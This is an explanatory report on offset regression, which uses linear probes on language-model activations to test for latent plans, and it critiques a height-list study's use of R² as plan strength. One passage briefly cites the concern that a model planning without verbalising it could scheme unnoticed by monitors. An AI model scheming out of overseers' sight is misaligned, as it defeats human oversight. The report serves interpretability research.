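# Offset regression as a test for latent plans in language models

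## What does it mean to look for a plan in a language model's activations?

Offset regression tests how well a language model's internal state at one point in a text predicts what the model will write later. A researcher records the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text, at some position t. The researcher then fits a regression that uses only those numbers to predict something about the output k positions later, where k is the offset. Some researchers interpret a close fit as a sign that the model had already formed a plan for the later output, and the closeness of the fit as the strength of that plan. This interpretation is open to dispute, partly because people mean different things by a plan.

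### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program selects one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Models that work in this way are autoregressive. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps. With x₁ for the first token, x₂ for the second and so on:

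P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor concerns a single token in the light of those before it. No factor stands for a sentence, a rhyme or a conclusion.

The way the program selects tokens affects how much later text can be read from earlier activations. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the prompt determines the whole continuation. The later text can in principle be computed from the start, although the activations at position t may hold little of it in a readable form. Under sampling, the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge at any point. The output at t+k then depends on random draws made after position t. The activations at t can't contain the results of those draws, though they may contain the probabilities of different results.

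### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer then adds two updates to it. The attention update brings in information from other positions. The other update comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time and transforms what the vector already holds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the step at layer ℓ as

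h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention update. For a sense of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each position. From here on, h_t means the residual stream at position t, at whichever layer the researcher chose to read.

After the last layer, the model converts h_t into the probabilities for token t+1. The vector at every position must therefore hold the information needed to predict the next token, alongside any information it holds about token t+8.

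Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so anything a regression finds in h_t about a later token was computed without access to that token. Later positions can attend to what the layers computed at t. A model could therefore work out a rhyme at the end of one line, store it there, and retrieve it when generating the last word of the next line. The exception is the vector after the final layer, which no later position can access and which is used only to choose token t+1.

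### Linear probes and R²

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a larger model's activations, without changing the larger model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews doubts about this method and refinements to it. Probes in that literature typically predict a linguistic property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. Offset regression instead trains a probe to predict something the model has not yet written.

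A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

ŷ = w · h_t + b

For a numerical target, ŷ is the prediction. For a categorical target, such as which token comes k places later, the probe computes one such sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities, and researchers usually report its accuracy. They restrict the probe to weighted sums because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a more flexible probe may compute the property itself from other information in the vector. Its success would then show only that the property can be computed from the activations, not that the model had encoded it there.

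The usual score for a numerical target is R², the share of the variance in the target that the regression accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Suppose the output at t+k is a number, and the model writes 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four texts. The average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If a probe predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7, its squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

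That 0.9 means little if the researcher chose the weights to fit these same four texts. Held-out R² is the same quantity calculated on texts that weren't used in the fitting. Suppose that in four new texts the model writes 3, 5, 5 and 7, and the probe, with its weights unchanged, predicts 4, 5, 6 and 5. The squared distances from the average add up to 8 and the squared errors to 6, so the held-out R² is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. The score can also be negative. If the probe had missed each new value by 2, the squared errors would have added up to 16 and R² would have been −1, which is worse than guessing the average every time.

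The gap between the two scores can be very large with activations. A probe that reads a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights to adjust. If the researcher has only a few dozen texts and doesn't constrain the weights, the probe can match almost any list of targets exactly, including random numbers.

A good held-out score shows that the information is decodable, meaning a probe can recover it from the activations. It doesn't show whether or how the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov observes that early work on probes largely assumed that the model uses what the probe finds.

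### Two ways to write a rhyme

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token. This objective has no separate term for how a line or an argument should end, yet models write couplets that rhyme and arguments that reach a conclusion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the most probable token at each step, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

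Two different processes could produce that second line, and a reader cannot tell from the couplet which one did. A model that improvises would generate "His hunger was like a starving" one plausible word at a time, and would choose a word that rhymes with "grab it" and fits the sentence only when it reached the last position. A model that plans would choose "rabbit" at the line break, then generate "like a" and "starving" because they lead to that word.

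Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected the model to improvise. They found instead that candidate rhymes were active before the model began the second line, and that it composed the line to end on one of them. They found such words in about half of the poems they examined, so the result does not cover every couplet, even for this model.

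Next-token training can reward this sort of looking ahead, as a much smaller example shows. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers describes asking Claude what you call someone who studies the stars. The answer is "An astronomer". To prefer "An" to "A", the model needs some information about the word that follows, so it has to look past the next token to predict that token better.

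A probe at the line break can succeed whether the model is improvising or writing towards a chosen ending, so its success doesn't show which the model is doing. Few words rhyme with "grab it", and fewer still fit in a sentence about a carrot. Even in the improvising model, attention may well have brought the topic of the first line and the sound of its last words into the activations at the line break. A probe that has learned to associate those clues with "rabbit" will then predict the word correctly, although the model has not yet selected a word. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a similar problem in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. Probes could recover the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, yet replacing those activations had almost no effect on which rhyme the model wrote.

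### Three claims under one word

When someone says that a model has a plan for a later output, the statement can amount to any of the following.

- **The later output is decodable now.** A probe on h_t predicts the output at t+k on new texts. In the couplet, this means that "rabbit" can be recovered from the activations at the line break.
- **The information was prepared for later use.** The model computes it at t because doing so improves predictions at later positions, over and above any help with token t+1. Since nobody wrote the computation by hand, the "because" refers to training: the computation is there because it paid off further on.
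- **The information changes what is written.** If a researcher removed "rabbit" from the activations at the line break, or put another word in its place, the model would write a different line.

A model's activations can predict later text even if the model hasn't prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task needs no preparation, because each number follows from the one before. Information can also change later text without any preparation for it. A model in the middle of a French sentence needs to represent the language to choose the next word, and later positions can read the same representation and stay in French. Conversely, a model may have learned to work out possible endings at line breaks because this helps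 on average, but still choose the ending of a particular couplet using other information.

Published work uses "plan" for different claims. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe can predict how long a model will reason before it produces the first reasoning token, with correlations above 0.8, and concludes that the models plan the length in advance. (A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.64.) *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) fits regressions from activations to later responses and uses R² to measure how strong the planning is. Both results concern what can be decoded from activations. Hanna and Ameisen object to this usage and require that the representation cause the model both to produce the later output and to write a context in which that output fits. In this report,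 "latent plan" has this stricter sense of an internal representation of a later output that also shapes the text leading to it. "Plan strength" refers only to how some authors interpret R².

Offset regression tests the decodability claim directly. A good fit is indirect evidence of preparation and use, and only to the extent that other explanations of the fit can be ruled out. In the couplet, the other explanation was that the first line had already narrowed the choice of rhyme. Testing preparation requires looking at what training rewards, and testing use requires altering the activations to see whether the text changes.

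How much of this is needed depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict what a model will write, to stop a harmful answer early, needs only decodability, provided that the probe keeps working on new texts. Barez and colleagues defend probes as detectors on similar grounds. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model that plans without putting the plan into words could scheme unnoticed by outside monitors. This is harder to settle with a regression, because showing that a model plans this way would require evidence that the hidden information steers what it writes.

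## How is an offset regression fitted, and what is its R² taken to show?

Haijiang Yan, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Adam Sanborn, psychologists at Warwick and Hong Kong, applied offset regression to simple lists of numbers in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (first submitted on 3 February 2026). They asked two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to make up the heights of random British adults, then tried to predict later heights from the activations at earlier points in the list.

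### From a list of heights to a regression

Yan and colleagues prompted each model to simulate guesses of the heights, in centimetres, of people drawn at random from the UK population. They asked for whole numbers separated by commas, with no other text, and ended the prompt with a starting height. They ran each model 69 times, with a different starting height between 151 and 220 cm each time, and collected sequences of 60 heights. (The range contains 70 whole numbers, and they don't explain the missing one.) They used greedy decoding to maximise any planning. This involves no random draws, so a model's sequences could differ only because of their starting heights.

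They chose this task for two reasons. Each output is a single number, so prediction error is easy to measure. They also prompted the model for independent random guesses, which they expected to reduce autocorrelation. Truly independent heights would not help predict one another the way consecutive sentences in a story do. However, a model may not produce independent numbers just because it is prompted to, especially under greedy decoding.

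As each model generated text, the researchers stored its activations for every new token, which were 4,096 numbers per layer for Llama and 3,584 for Qwen. They did this at many layers because information may be readable at one layer but not at another, and they ran the later steps separately for each layer.

The next step is to pair activations with later outputs. Suppose Llama writes "182, 163, 159, 171". The vector at the comma after 182 forms one pair with 163, another with 159 and another with 171, each at a different offset. The researcher collects all the pairs that share an offset into a table, with one row per pair, one column for each number in the vector and a final column for the target. The regression for offset k is then

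y_(t+k) = w_k · h_t + b_k + error

where y_(t+k) is the height at position t+k. Both the weights w_k and the constant b_k carry the subscript k because each offset has its own fit. The probe that predicts the next height may therefore rely on quite different parts of the vector from the probe that predicts the tenth. Finally, the researcher calculates R² for each fit.

### Choosing a target

A height is a convenient target because the error depends on how far the prediction is from the true value. If the model writes 172 and the probe predicts 171, the squared error is 1. If the target is instead the token itself, 171 is as wrong as any other incorrect token, including 210.

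Token targets suit ordinary text, where most words have no natural numerical scale, but predictable tokens can inflate a probe's accuracy. If Llama writes each height in the height lists as one token followed by a comma and a space, two tokens in every three are commas or spaces. A probe that detects the current token's type can predict whether a comma or a space lies k places ahead, and so get two-thirds of the tokens right without any information about the heights. Researchers can avoid this by selecting the tokens that matter or grouping tokens into categories. In Ma and Rui's rhyming experiments, for example, the target was the rhyme of the coming line.

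When a model samples the number it writes, that number is a noisy target for a probe. The probes in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) instead predict properties of the distribution the number is drawn from, such as its mean, median and quantiles. These are fixed before sampling, so a probe can in principle predict them exactly.

A third option is to predict a later hidden state, h_(t+k), from h_t. The target is then a vector and the weights form a matrix, which has 4,096 × 4,096, or nearly 17 million, entries for a model with 4,096 numbers per position. The researcher can feed the predicted state through the model's remaining layers and see which token comes out, without first choosing which property of the output to look for. R² is harder to interpret here. The usual practice in scikit-learn's *Lasso*, part of a standard Python library for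 fitting regressions, is to compute R² for each number in the target vector and take the plain average, so a number that barely affects the output counts as much as one that determines it.

*ParaScopes* (2025) decodes a longer stretch of text, the content of upcoming paragraphs, from the residual stream. This requires a more complex decoder than a single weighted sum.

### Why the weights need a penalty

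Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. It works well when the table has many more rows than columns. For Llama, the table at any single position in the height lists has 69 rows, one per sequence, but 4,096 columns.

*An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (James et al., 2023) explains that when there are more columns than rows, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data with no error, and they typically predict new data very poorly. For example, suppose two texts have the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) and the heights 160 cm and 180 cm. The weights (160, 180, 0) and (0, 100, 80) both reproduce these heights exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer either set. But for a third text with the vector (1, 1, 0), the first set predicts 340 cm and the second predicts 100 cm.

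A penalty gives the fit a reason to prefer some weights over others, by adding a cost for large weights to the quantity that the fit minimises. The two common versions are ridge regression and LASSO, which stands for least absolute shrinkage and selection operator. With n rows in the table, they minimise

ridge: (1/2n) Σ(y − ŷ)² + (α/2) Σ w²

LASSO: (1/2n) Σ(y − ŷ)² + α Σ |w|

where the researcher sets α, the strength of the penalty. With α at zero, both reduce to least squares. The LASSO formula is the one in scikit-learn; other software may scale the terms differently.

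Ridge shrinks weights without removing them, while LASSO sets many to exactly zero. Suppose a table has a single column, scaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1, and α is 0.3. If least squares gives a weight of 2, ridge reduces it to 2/1.3, about 1.54, and LASSO reduces it to 2 − 0.3, or 1.7. If least squares gives 0.2, ridge reduces it to about 0.15, but LASSO reduces it to 0. This happens because ridge penalizes the square of the weight, so its pull toward zero weakens as the weight shrinks, while LASSO's pull stays constant.

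Ridge therefore suits information spread thinly over many coordinates, and LASSO suits information concentrated in a few. Neither choice shows which coordinates the model uses. Yan and colleagues suggest that the regression weights could represent the planning behaviour at a given position, but with so many columns the weights are a poor guide to it. Stanford's course notes *High-dimensional regression* warn that many sets of predictors, some with no overlap, can yield models that look equally good. When two coordinates carry nearly the same information, LASSO may keep one and drop the other only because of a small difference in the sample.

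A penalty also doesn't rule out overfitting. If α is small, LASSO can still keep as many weights as there are rows, which is enough to match every target. Researchers usually choose α by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, fit the rest with several values of α, and keep the value that best predicts the part they set aside. With activations, setting aside whole sequences is safer than setting aside single rows, because neighbouring rows from one sequence can be nearly identical.

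Yan and colleagues used LASSO with α fixed at 0.3 for every fit. How strict that is depends on the units. Under scikit-learn's formula, LASSO leaves a coordinate out when its covariance with the unexplained part of the target is below α. If the heights at some position have a standard deviation of 10 cm and a coordinate of the vector has a standard deviation of 1, a covariance of 0.3 is a correlation of only 0.03. Two unrelated lists of 69 numbers typically show a correlation of about 0.12 by chance, so LASSO would keep many coordinates that are unrelated to the heights. If the coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, the threshold would be a correlation of 0.3, which excludes most chance correlations, though probably not the largest among 4,096. Yan and colleagues don't name the software, give the scale of the activations or say whether they rescaled them, so a reader can't tell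 which case is closer.

This would matter less if R² were computed on held-out sequences, but the paper mentions none. It describes R² as "fitting goodness" and refers to all 69 sequences as training data, so the scores were most likely computed on the same sequences used to fit the weights.

### Two curves from the same data

An offset regression can produce two different curves, and Yan, Zhu and Sanborn report both. One plots R² against the offset k. For each k, the researcher pools the pairs from every position in every sequence and fits one regression. If the curve falls quickly, the activations hold readable information about the near future but little about the distant future. Yan and colleagues used offsets from 0 to 172 tokens, which they describe as up to 58 heights ahead.

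The other curve plots R² against position, with the offset held fixed. The researcher fits a separate regression at each position, using only the vectors from that position. Yan and colleagues set the offset at 8 and fitted a regression at each comma, with one row for each of the 69 sequences. If this curve rises, later vectors predict what comes 8 tokens later better than early vectors do.

The R² scores on the two curves aren't directly comparable. In the pooled fit, R² measures errors against the average of all heights at all positions. If the heights drifted upwards during a sequence, a probe could score well just by decoding position in the list. In the fit at a single comma, every row comes from the same position, so a probe can score well only by picking up differences between the 69 sequences.

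The number of rows available for the regression also falls as the offset grows. A list of 60 heights has 59 commas from which to predict the next height, but only 10 from which to predict the height 50 places ahead. Over 69 sequences, that gives 4,071 rows at the short offset and 690 at the long one. Fewer rows make overfitting easier, which would raise R² at long offsets if the score came from the fitted data, so overfitting is unlikely to explain a fall in R². However, the rows at long offsets all pair an early vector with a late height. If early vectors are poor predictors at any distance, some of the fall is due to their position in the list as well as the distance to the target.

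### Which height is eight tokens ahead?

The number of tokens in each list entry depends on how the model splits numbers. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes, and its three-digit tokens contain only digits, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on adding a calculator to that model. A height such as 163 is therefore one token. With the comma and the space, each entry in the list takes three tokens.

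Qwen2.5, by contrast, uses one token per digit and a separate token for the space before a number, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) notes. *Benford's Curse* (2025), a study of digit bias, also lists Qwen2.5-7B among the single-digit models and LLaMA3.1-8B among those that use several digits per token. Each height in Qwen's list should then take five tokens, counting the space and comma. For the list "182, 163, 159, 171", read at the comma after 182, the token positions are as follows.

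| Offset from the comma | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | comma | comma |
| 1 | space | space |
| 2 | 163 | 1 |
| 3 | comma | 6 |
| 4 | space | 3 |
| 5 | 159 | comma |
| 6 | comma | space |
| 7 | space | 1 |
| 8 | 171 | 5 |

For Llama, an offset of 8 reaches the third upcoming height, so the probe has to predict 171 before the model has written 163 or 159. For Qwen, an offset of 8 raw tokens would reach only the middle digit of the second upcoming height.

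Yan and colleagues use the Llama pattern for both models. They place the commas at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, three steps per height, and describe the target 8 steps later as a height. This works for Qwen only if they first merged the digits of each number into a single step. If they did, the Qwen probe also predicts the third upcoming height, which is 12 to 14 raw tokens away. But they don't describe any merging or specify which digit's activations would represent a merged number, which makes the Qwen results harder to interpret.

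A smaller ambiguity is where the count starts. The paper defines the vector at position t as a function of the prompt and the outputs before t. Taken literally, this makes offset 0 the token the model is about to write, which would be offset 1 if the count started at the last token the model had read. The target is the third upcoming height under either convention, but the convention affects whether a high R² at offset 0 means that the vector reflects a number already in the text or holds the number the model is about to write.

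### What the height experiment found

On the first curve, R² was above zero at almost every layer of both models and fell steeply as the offset grew. The result also depended on the kind of token the researchers read the vector from. Activations at commas predicted later heights from the early layers onwards. Activations at the heights themselves mostly reflected the current number in the early and middle layers, and carried information about later numbers only in the later layers.

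On the second curve, with the offset fixed at 8, R² rose along the sequence to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen. The published curves cover layers 15 to 25 of Llama and 10 to 20 of Qwen. An R² of 0.8 means the typical error is about 45% of the standard deviation of the heights at that position, since the square root of 1 − 0.8 is about 0.45. If that standard deviation were 10 cm, the probe would typically miss by about 4.5 cm.

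Yan and colleagues write that R² "indicates the strength of the planning" at a given distance. On the second curve, they describe R² as adherence to a plan the model formed eight steps earlier. On this reading, the steep fall on the first curve shows that the models plan only a short way ahead, and the rise on the second shows that they keep to their plans more closely as they go on.

The positive scores on the first curve are weaker evidence of planning across almost all layers than the paper takes them to be. A LASSO fit with a constant can't score below zero on its own training data, because setting every weight to zero already gives an R² of 0, and the fit departs from that only when doing so reduces the errors. Without held-out sequences, one would expect a small positive R² even from activations that contain nothing about later heights.

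The rise on the second curve is better evidence that something changes, because every fit along it has the same number of rows and columns. Overfitting could still contribute. A fixed α penalises relatively less when the targets are more spread out, so R² would tend to rise if the 69 sequences drifted apart, and the paper doesn't report the spread at each position. But a rise to 0.8 or higher is large enough that it may well reflect a real increase in how predictable the heights are. The cause would still be unclear, because a list can also become predictable by falling into a pattern.

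### The Bayesian account

Yan and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Blondel and colleagues that next-token training is equivalent to training on whole sequences, so in theory it should teach a model to take whole continuations into account. Yet studies that decode future tokens from activations mostly find information about the near future. To explain this mismatch, Yan and colleagues propose that models form plans for whole responses but revise them early on.

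They describe the choice of a plan with Bayes' rule. Let I be the text in the context so far and s a possible whole response. Leaving out their symbol for the task domain, the account is

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

The prior, P(s), is how likely response s is for this type of task in general, as learned in training. The likelihood, P(I | s), is how well the response accounts for the text in the context. The main assumption is that models represent human-written text with more uncertainty than the kind of text they write themselves. When the context is only a human prompt, many responses fit it about equally well, so the preferred response depends mostly on the prior. As the model's own text fills the context, the likelihood has more influence, and the preferred response can change.

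Suppose there are two possible continuations, A and B, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. The human prompt slightly favours B, with likelihoods of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.32 and 0.12, so A has a probability of about 73%. After the model has written some text, the likelihood of A drops to 0.05 and that of B stays at 0.6. The products are now 0.04 and 0.12, so B has a probability of 75%. A probe that read the activations at the start would have found A and predicted the later text wrongly.

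On this account, a low R² when predicting a late height from an early vector doesn't count against planning, because the model may have had a plan and then changed it. A high R² counts as planning too, so no result on the first curve could refute the account. The second curve is a better test. Revisions should become smaller as the model's own text accumulates, so R² at a fixed offset should rise and then level off, and the researchers did observe a rise.

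The height experiment can't separate the effect of the model's own text from the effect of a longer list, because each number the model generates adds to its own text and lengthens the list. A comparison with lists of equal length whose early heights came from a person or a random number generator would help to separate the two effects. The researchers also didn't measure the uncertainty that the explanation relies on. They could have estimated it by sampling many continuations from each context and measuring how much they varied.

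### The Gaussian-sampling experiment

A second experiment comes closer to that comparison, though it involves no regression on activations. Yan and colleagues drew 64 numbers from a Gaussian distribution and asked each model, without telling it the mean, to continue the list with 64 more. They then gave the model only its own 64 numbers and asked for another 64. They repeated this 100 times for each of seven means between −50 and 50. The account predicts that the first numbers after the outside samples will be biased, that the bias will shrink as the model generates more, and that a model continuing its own numbers will start with less bias.

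The early numbers were pulled towards roughly −30, and later ones settled close to the true mean. When the true mean was 10, for example, Llama's first number averaged −1.91 after the outside samples and 9.39 after its own samples.

The results for starting points are more mixed than that example suggests. Llama's first number differed significantly from the true mean in six of the seven conditions after outside samples, and in four after its own samples. For Qwen, the counts were four and two. These totals favour the account. But when Llama's two starting points were compared directly, they differed significantly in five of the seven conditions, and in two of those five the model started further from the true mean after its own samples. With a true mean of 30, it started at 29.41 after outside samples and at 33.68 after its own. Qwen's two starting points did not differ significantly in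 any condition.

The experiment supports the claim that an early bias later fades, and gives weaker support to the claim that the model's own text removes it. The experiment also examined only the numbers the models wrote. A model could correct a bias by adjusting to the samples one number at a time, without representing the numbers still to come.

Yan and colleagues name generality as a major limitation, because free text may not show the same patterns. A height list has a fixed format with a number at regular intervals, so the target at an offset of 8 is always of the same kind. In an essay, the token 8 places ahead might be a name, a full stop or half a word, so a regression that predicts a single number would no longer apply.

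## How can autocorrelation produce a high R² without a plan?

If someone writing a list of heights tends to stay near the last number, the height after 185 is more likely to be 180 than 155. Such a list is autocorrelated, meaning that its values correlate with earlier ones, so recent values partly predict the next few. A language model's activations hold a lot of information about the recent text, because choosing the next token requires it. A regression from activations to later outputs can therefore have a high R² even if the model has not planned those outputs.

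### A list with no plan in it

A simple random process shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that height number t in list i is

y_(i,t) = a_i + u_(i,t)

where a_i is a fixed level for the whole list and u is the current deviation from that level. The deviation follows

u_t = φ · u_(t−1) + noise

With φ at 0.8, four-fifths of each deviation carries over to the next height, and fresh noise comes on top. The process has no plan, because nothing at time t contains the noise still to come. (Under greedy decoding, the noise stands for whatever a linear probe can't read from the current activations.)

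Suppose the activations record only a_i and u_t, which both describe the list so far. The best prediction k heights ahead is then a_i + φ^k · u_t. If a list with a level of 180 has just reached 190, its deviation of 10 should shrink to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, so the prediction for the third upcoming height is about 185. Since k counts heights rather than tokens, the third upcoming height after a comma in Llama's lists is at a token offset of 8.

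Let ρ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences in level between lists. The probe's errors come only from the noise added after time t, which gives

R² = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − φ^(2k)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)φ^(2k)

With ρ = 0.6 and φ = 0.8, R² is 0.86 for the next height and 0.70 for the third. It never falls below 0.6, however far ahead the probe predicts, because the level of the list never changes. Someone who used R² to measure plan strength would wrongly conclude that this process has a firm plan for its next height and a looser plan for every height after that.

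Two checks would expose the mistake. The first is a baseline that predicts the later height from earlier heights, without any activations. Heights k places apart have a correlation of ρ + (1 − ρ)φ^k, so a baseline that uses only the most recent height has an R² equal to the square of this. The second check is centring, which subtracts each list's average from its heights before the fit. This removes the differences in level between lists and leaves an R² of about φ^(2k).

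| Heights ahead | Level and deviation known | Last height only | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The last height alone gives nearly the full score at short range. A baseline that also used the average of all earlier heights would estimate the level and close most of the remaining gap. Centring is a stricter check, but if a model had decided at the outset to list tall people, centring would remove the evidence of that decision, which would appear in the data as a high a_i.

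The same process can also produce an R² curve that rises along the list, with no more lookahead at the end than at the start. Suppose a researcher fits a separate regression at each comma, with one row per list. Then ρ is the share of the variance among rows that comes from lasting differences in level. If the lists fluctuate a lot at first and later settle at different levels, ρ rises. With φ at 0.8 and the target three heights ahead, R² is 0.41 when ρ is 0.2, 0.70 when ρ is 0.6, and 0.93 when ρ is 0.9. An R² of 0.8 requires a ρ of about 0.73.

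### Does asking for independent guesses help?

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan and colleagues anticipate this objection and rely on their request for independent guesses to keep autocorrelation low. But people and language models both tend to produce related guesses even when asked for independent ones. If the heights really were unrelated, the defence would be good, because a probe that succeeded on new lists would have to be using something other than the earlier heights.

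The task comes from research on how people fail to generate random sequences. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to produce random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom. They then reshuffled each person's list 10,000 times to see what independent heights would look like. Consecutive heights differed by 9.98 cm on average in the real lists and by 18.42 cm in the reshuffled ones. People also changed direction in 47% of transitions, compared with the 65% expected by chance, so a rising run tended to keep rising.

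If the heights were roughly bell-shaped, steps of that size would imply a correlation of about 0.7 between neighbouring heights, close to the φ of 0.8 used above. That correlation alone would give an R² of only about 0.12 (0.7⁶) three heights ahead. Human-like autocorrelation could produce an R² of 0.8 at that distance only if there were also lasting differences between lists.

Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of random digits from GPT-3.5. Each digit appeared about 10% of the time, as it should, but the model repeated the previous digit in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 10% for truly random digits and 7.6% for people. The digits were therefore not independent, but this dependence would barely help a linear probe. If a process never repeats the last digit and picks evenly among the other nine, the correlation between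 neighbouring digits is −1/9 and R² is about 0.01.

Other models show much stronger patterns. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits in one response, and the output repeated every 10 values. A list that cycles through all ten digits contains each one equally often but is completely predictable. When they instead requested one digit at a time and showed the model only its last answer, the autocorrelation was strong and changed sign with each additional lag. A negative φ gives a probe the same R² as a positive φ of the same size, because the formula contains only even powers of φ.

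Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, give a reason to expect the numbers in a list to depend on each other. They asked 11 models for 1,000 independent samples from each of 15 distributions. When the model wrote all the samples in one response, the median model matched 7% of the distributions. When each sample came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models matched none. Zhao, Du and Wang attribute the difference to models correcting themselves as they go, which is possible only if later numbers depend on earlier ones. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a direct test for autocorrelation and also concludes that language models' samples aren't fully independent.

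None of these studies examined height lists from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B under greedy decoding. But the design of the height study makes it hard for the lists to be independent of their starting heights, which have a standard deviation of about 20 cm. Because decoding is greedy, any variance between the lists at a given comma must come from those starting heights. Later heights could depend on the start in a complicated way that would be hard to exploit with a probe. They could also stay higher in lists that began higher, and the starting heights would then supply the a_i in the example.

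### Lists that repeat themselves

Greedy decoding can also lead a model into a loop, repeating the same text until it reaches its length limit. In the list "182, 163, 159, 182, 163, 159", the third upcoming height at the comma after the first 182 is 182 again, so a probe that reads the current height predicts it perfectly. In a loop of four heights, the third upcoming height is the same as the one before the current height, which is also already in the text. Such lists are as predictable as the even numbers in Hanna and Ameisen's example, and the model needs as little preparation to write them.

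*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when a model can no longer leave a loop. Under greedy decoding, the loop continues for as long as the token that continues it is more probable than any other token at every position. This condition becomes easier to satisfy with each repetition, because the repeated text makes another repetition more probable.

They measured this in eleven instruction-tuned models, including the Llama and Qwen models of the height study, by giving them text that already repeated a passage up to 200 times. Between 71% and 100% of the passages would have been locked throughout the last ten repetitions under top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability, here 0.9. Greedy decoding locks every position that top-p sampling locks, so its percentages would be at least as high.

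Those results concern leaving a loop and give little evidence of how often a model enters one. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran models on competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding. One small reasoning model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses, while its larger teacher model looped in 4%. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little. However, free text about mathematics is very different from a list of numbers in a fixed format. Chen and Wang found that, even with random sampling, Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of cases on prompts for structured output, compared with 7% on prompts for prose.

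If lists in the height study started looping at different points, more of them would be looping later in the sequence. R² at a fixed offset would then rise along the sequence and could approach 1.0, as it did for Qwen. Loops are visible in the output, so a researcher can count them and recompute R² using only the heights before each list starts to repeat. Comparison with a baseline that copies the height from one loop earlier would also reveal the loops.

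### Drift with position or elapsed time

Lists can also all follow the same trend. Suppose the heights in every list of 60 rise by half a centimetre per height, with random scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A probe that reads only the position in the list can predict the trend. In a fit that pools all positions, it gets an R² of 0.74 for the next height.

The probe's R² falls as the offset grows, from 0.43 at an offset of 30 heights to 0.08 at an offset of 50. The probe reads the position just as well at the larger offset. But at an offset of 50, the only heights left to predict are the last ten in the list, and the trend covers just 5 cm over those ten, so R² falls because there is less variation to predict. A reader who saw only the curve of R² against offset could easily mistake it for a plan that fades with distance.

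Lists like these are likely to drift somewhat. In Yan and colleagues' own Gaussian-sampling experiment, the early numbers were biased and the later ones moved towards the true mean. Gu and colleagues found that when a model writes a batch of numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the first few always fall in a narrow range. A shared trend can raise R² only in a pooled fit. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting the average height at each position before fitting, or can report how well position alone predicts the target.

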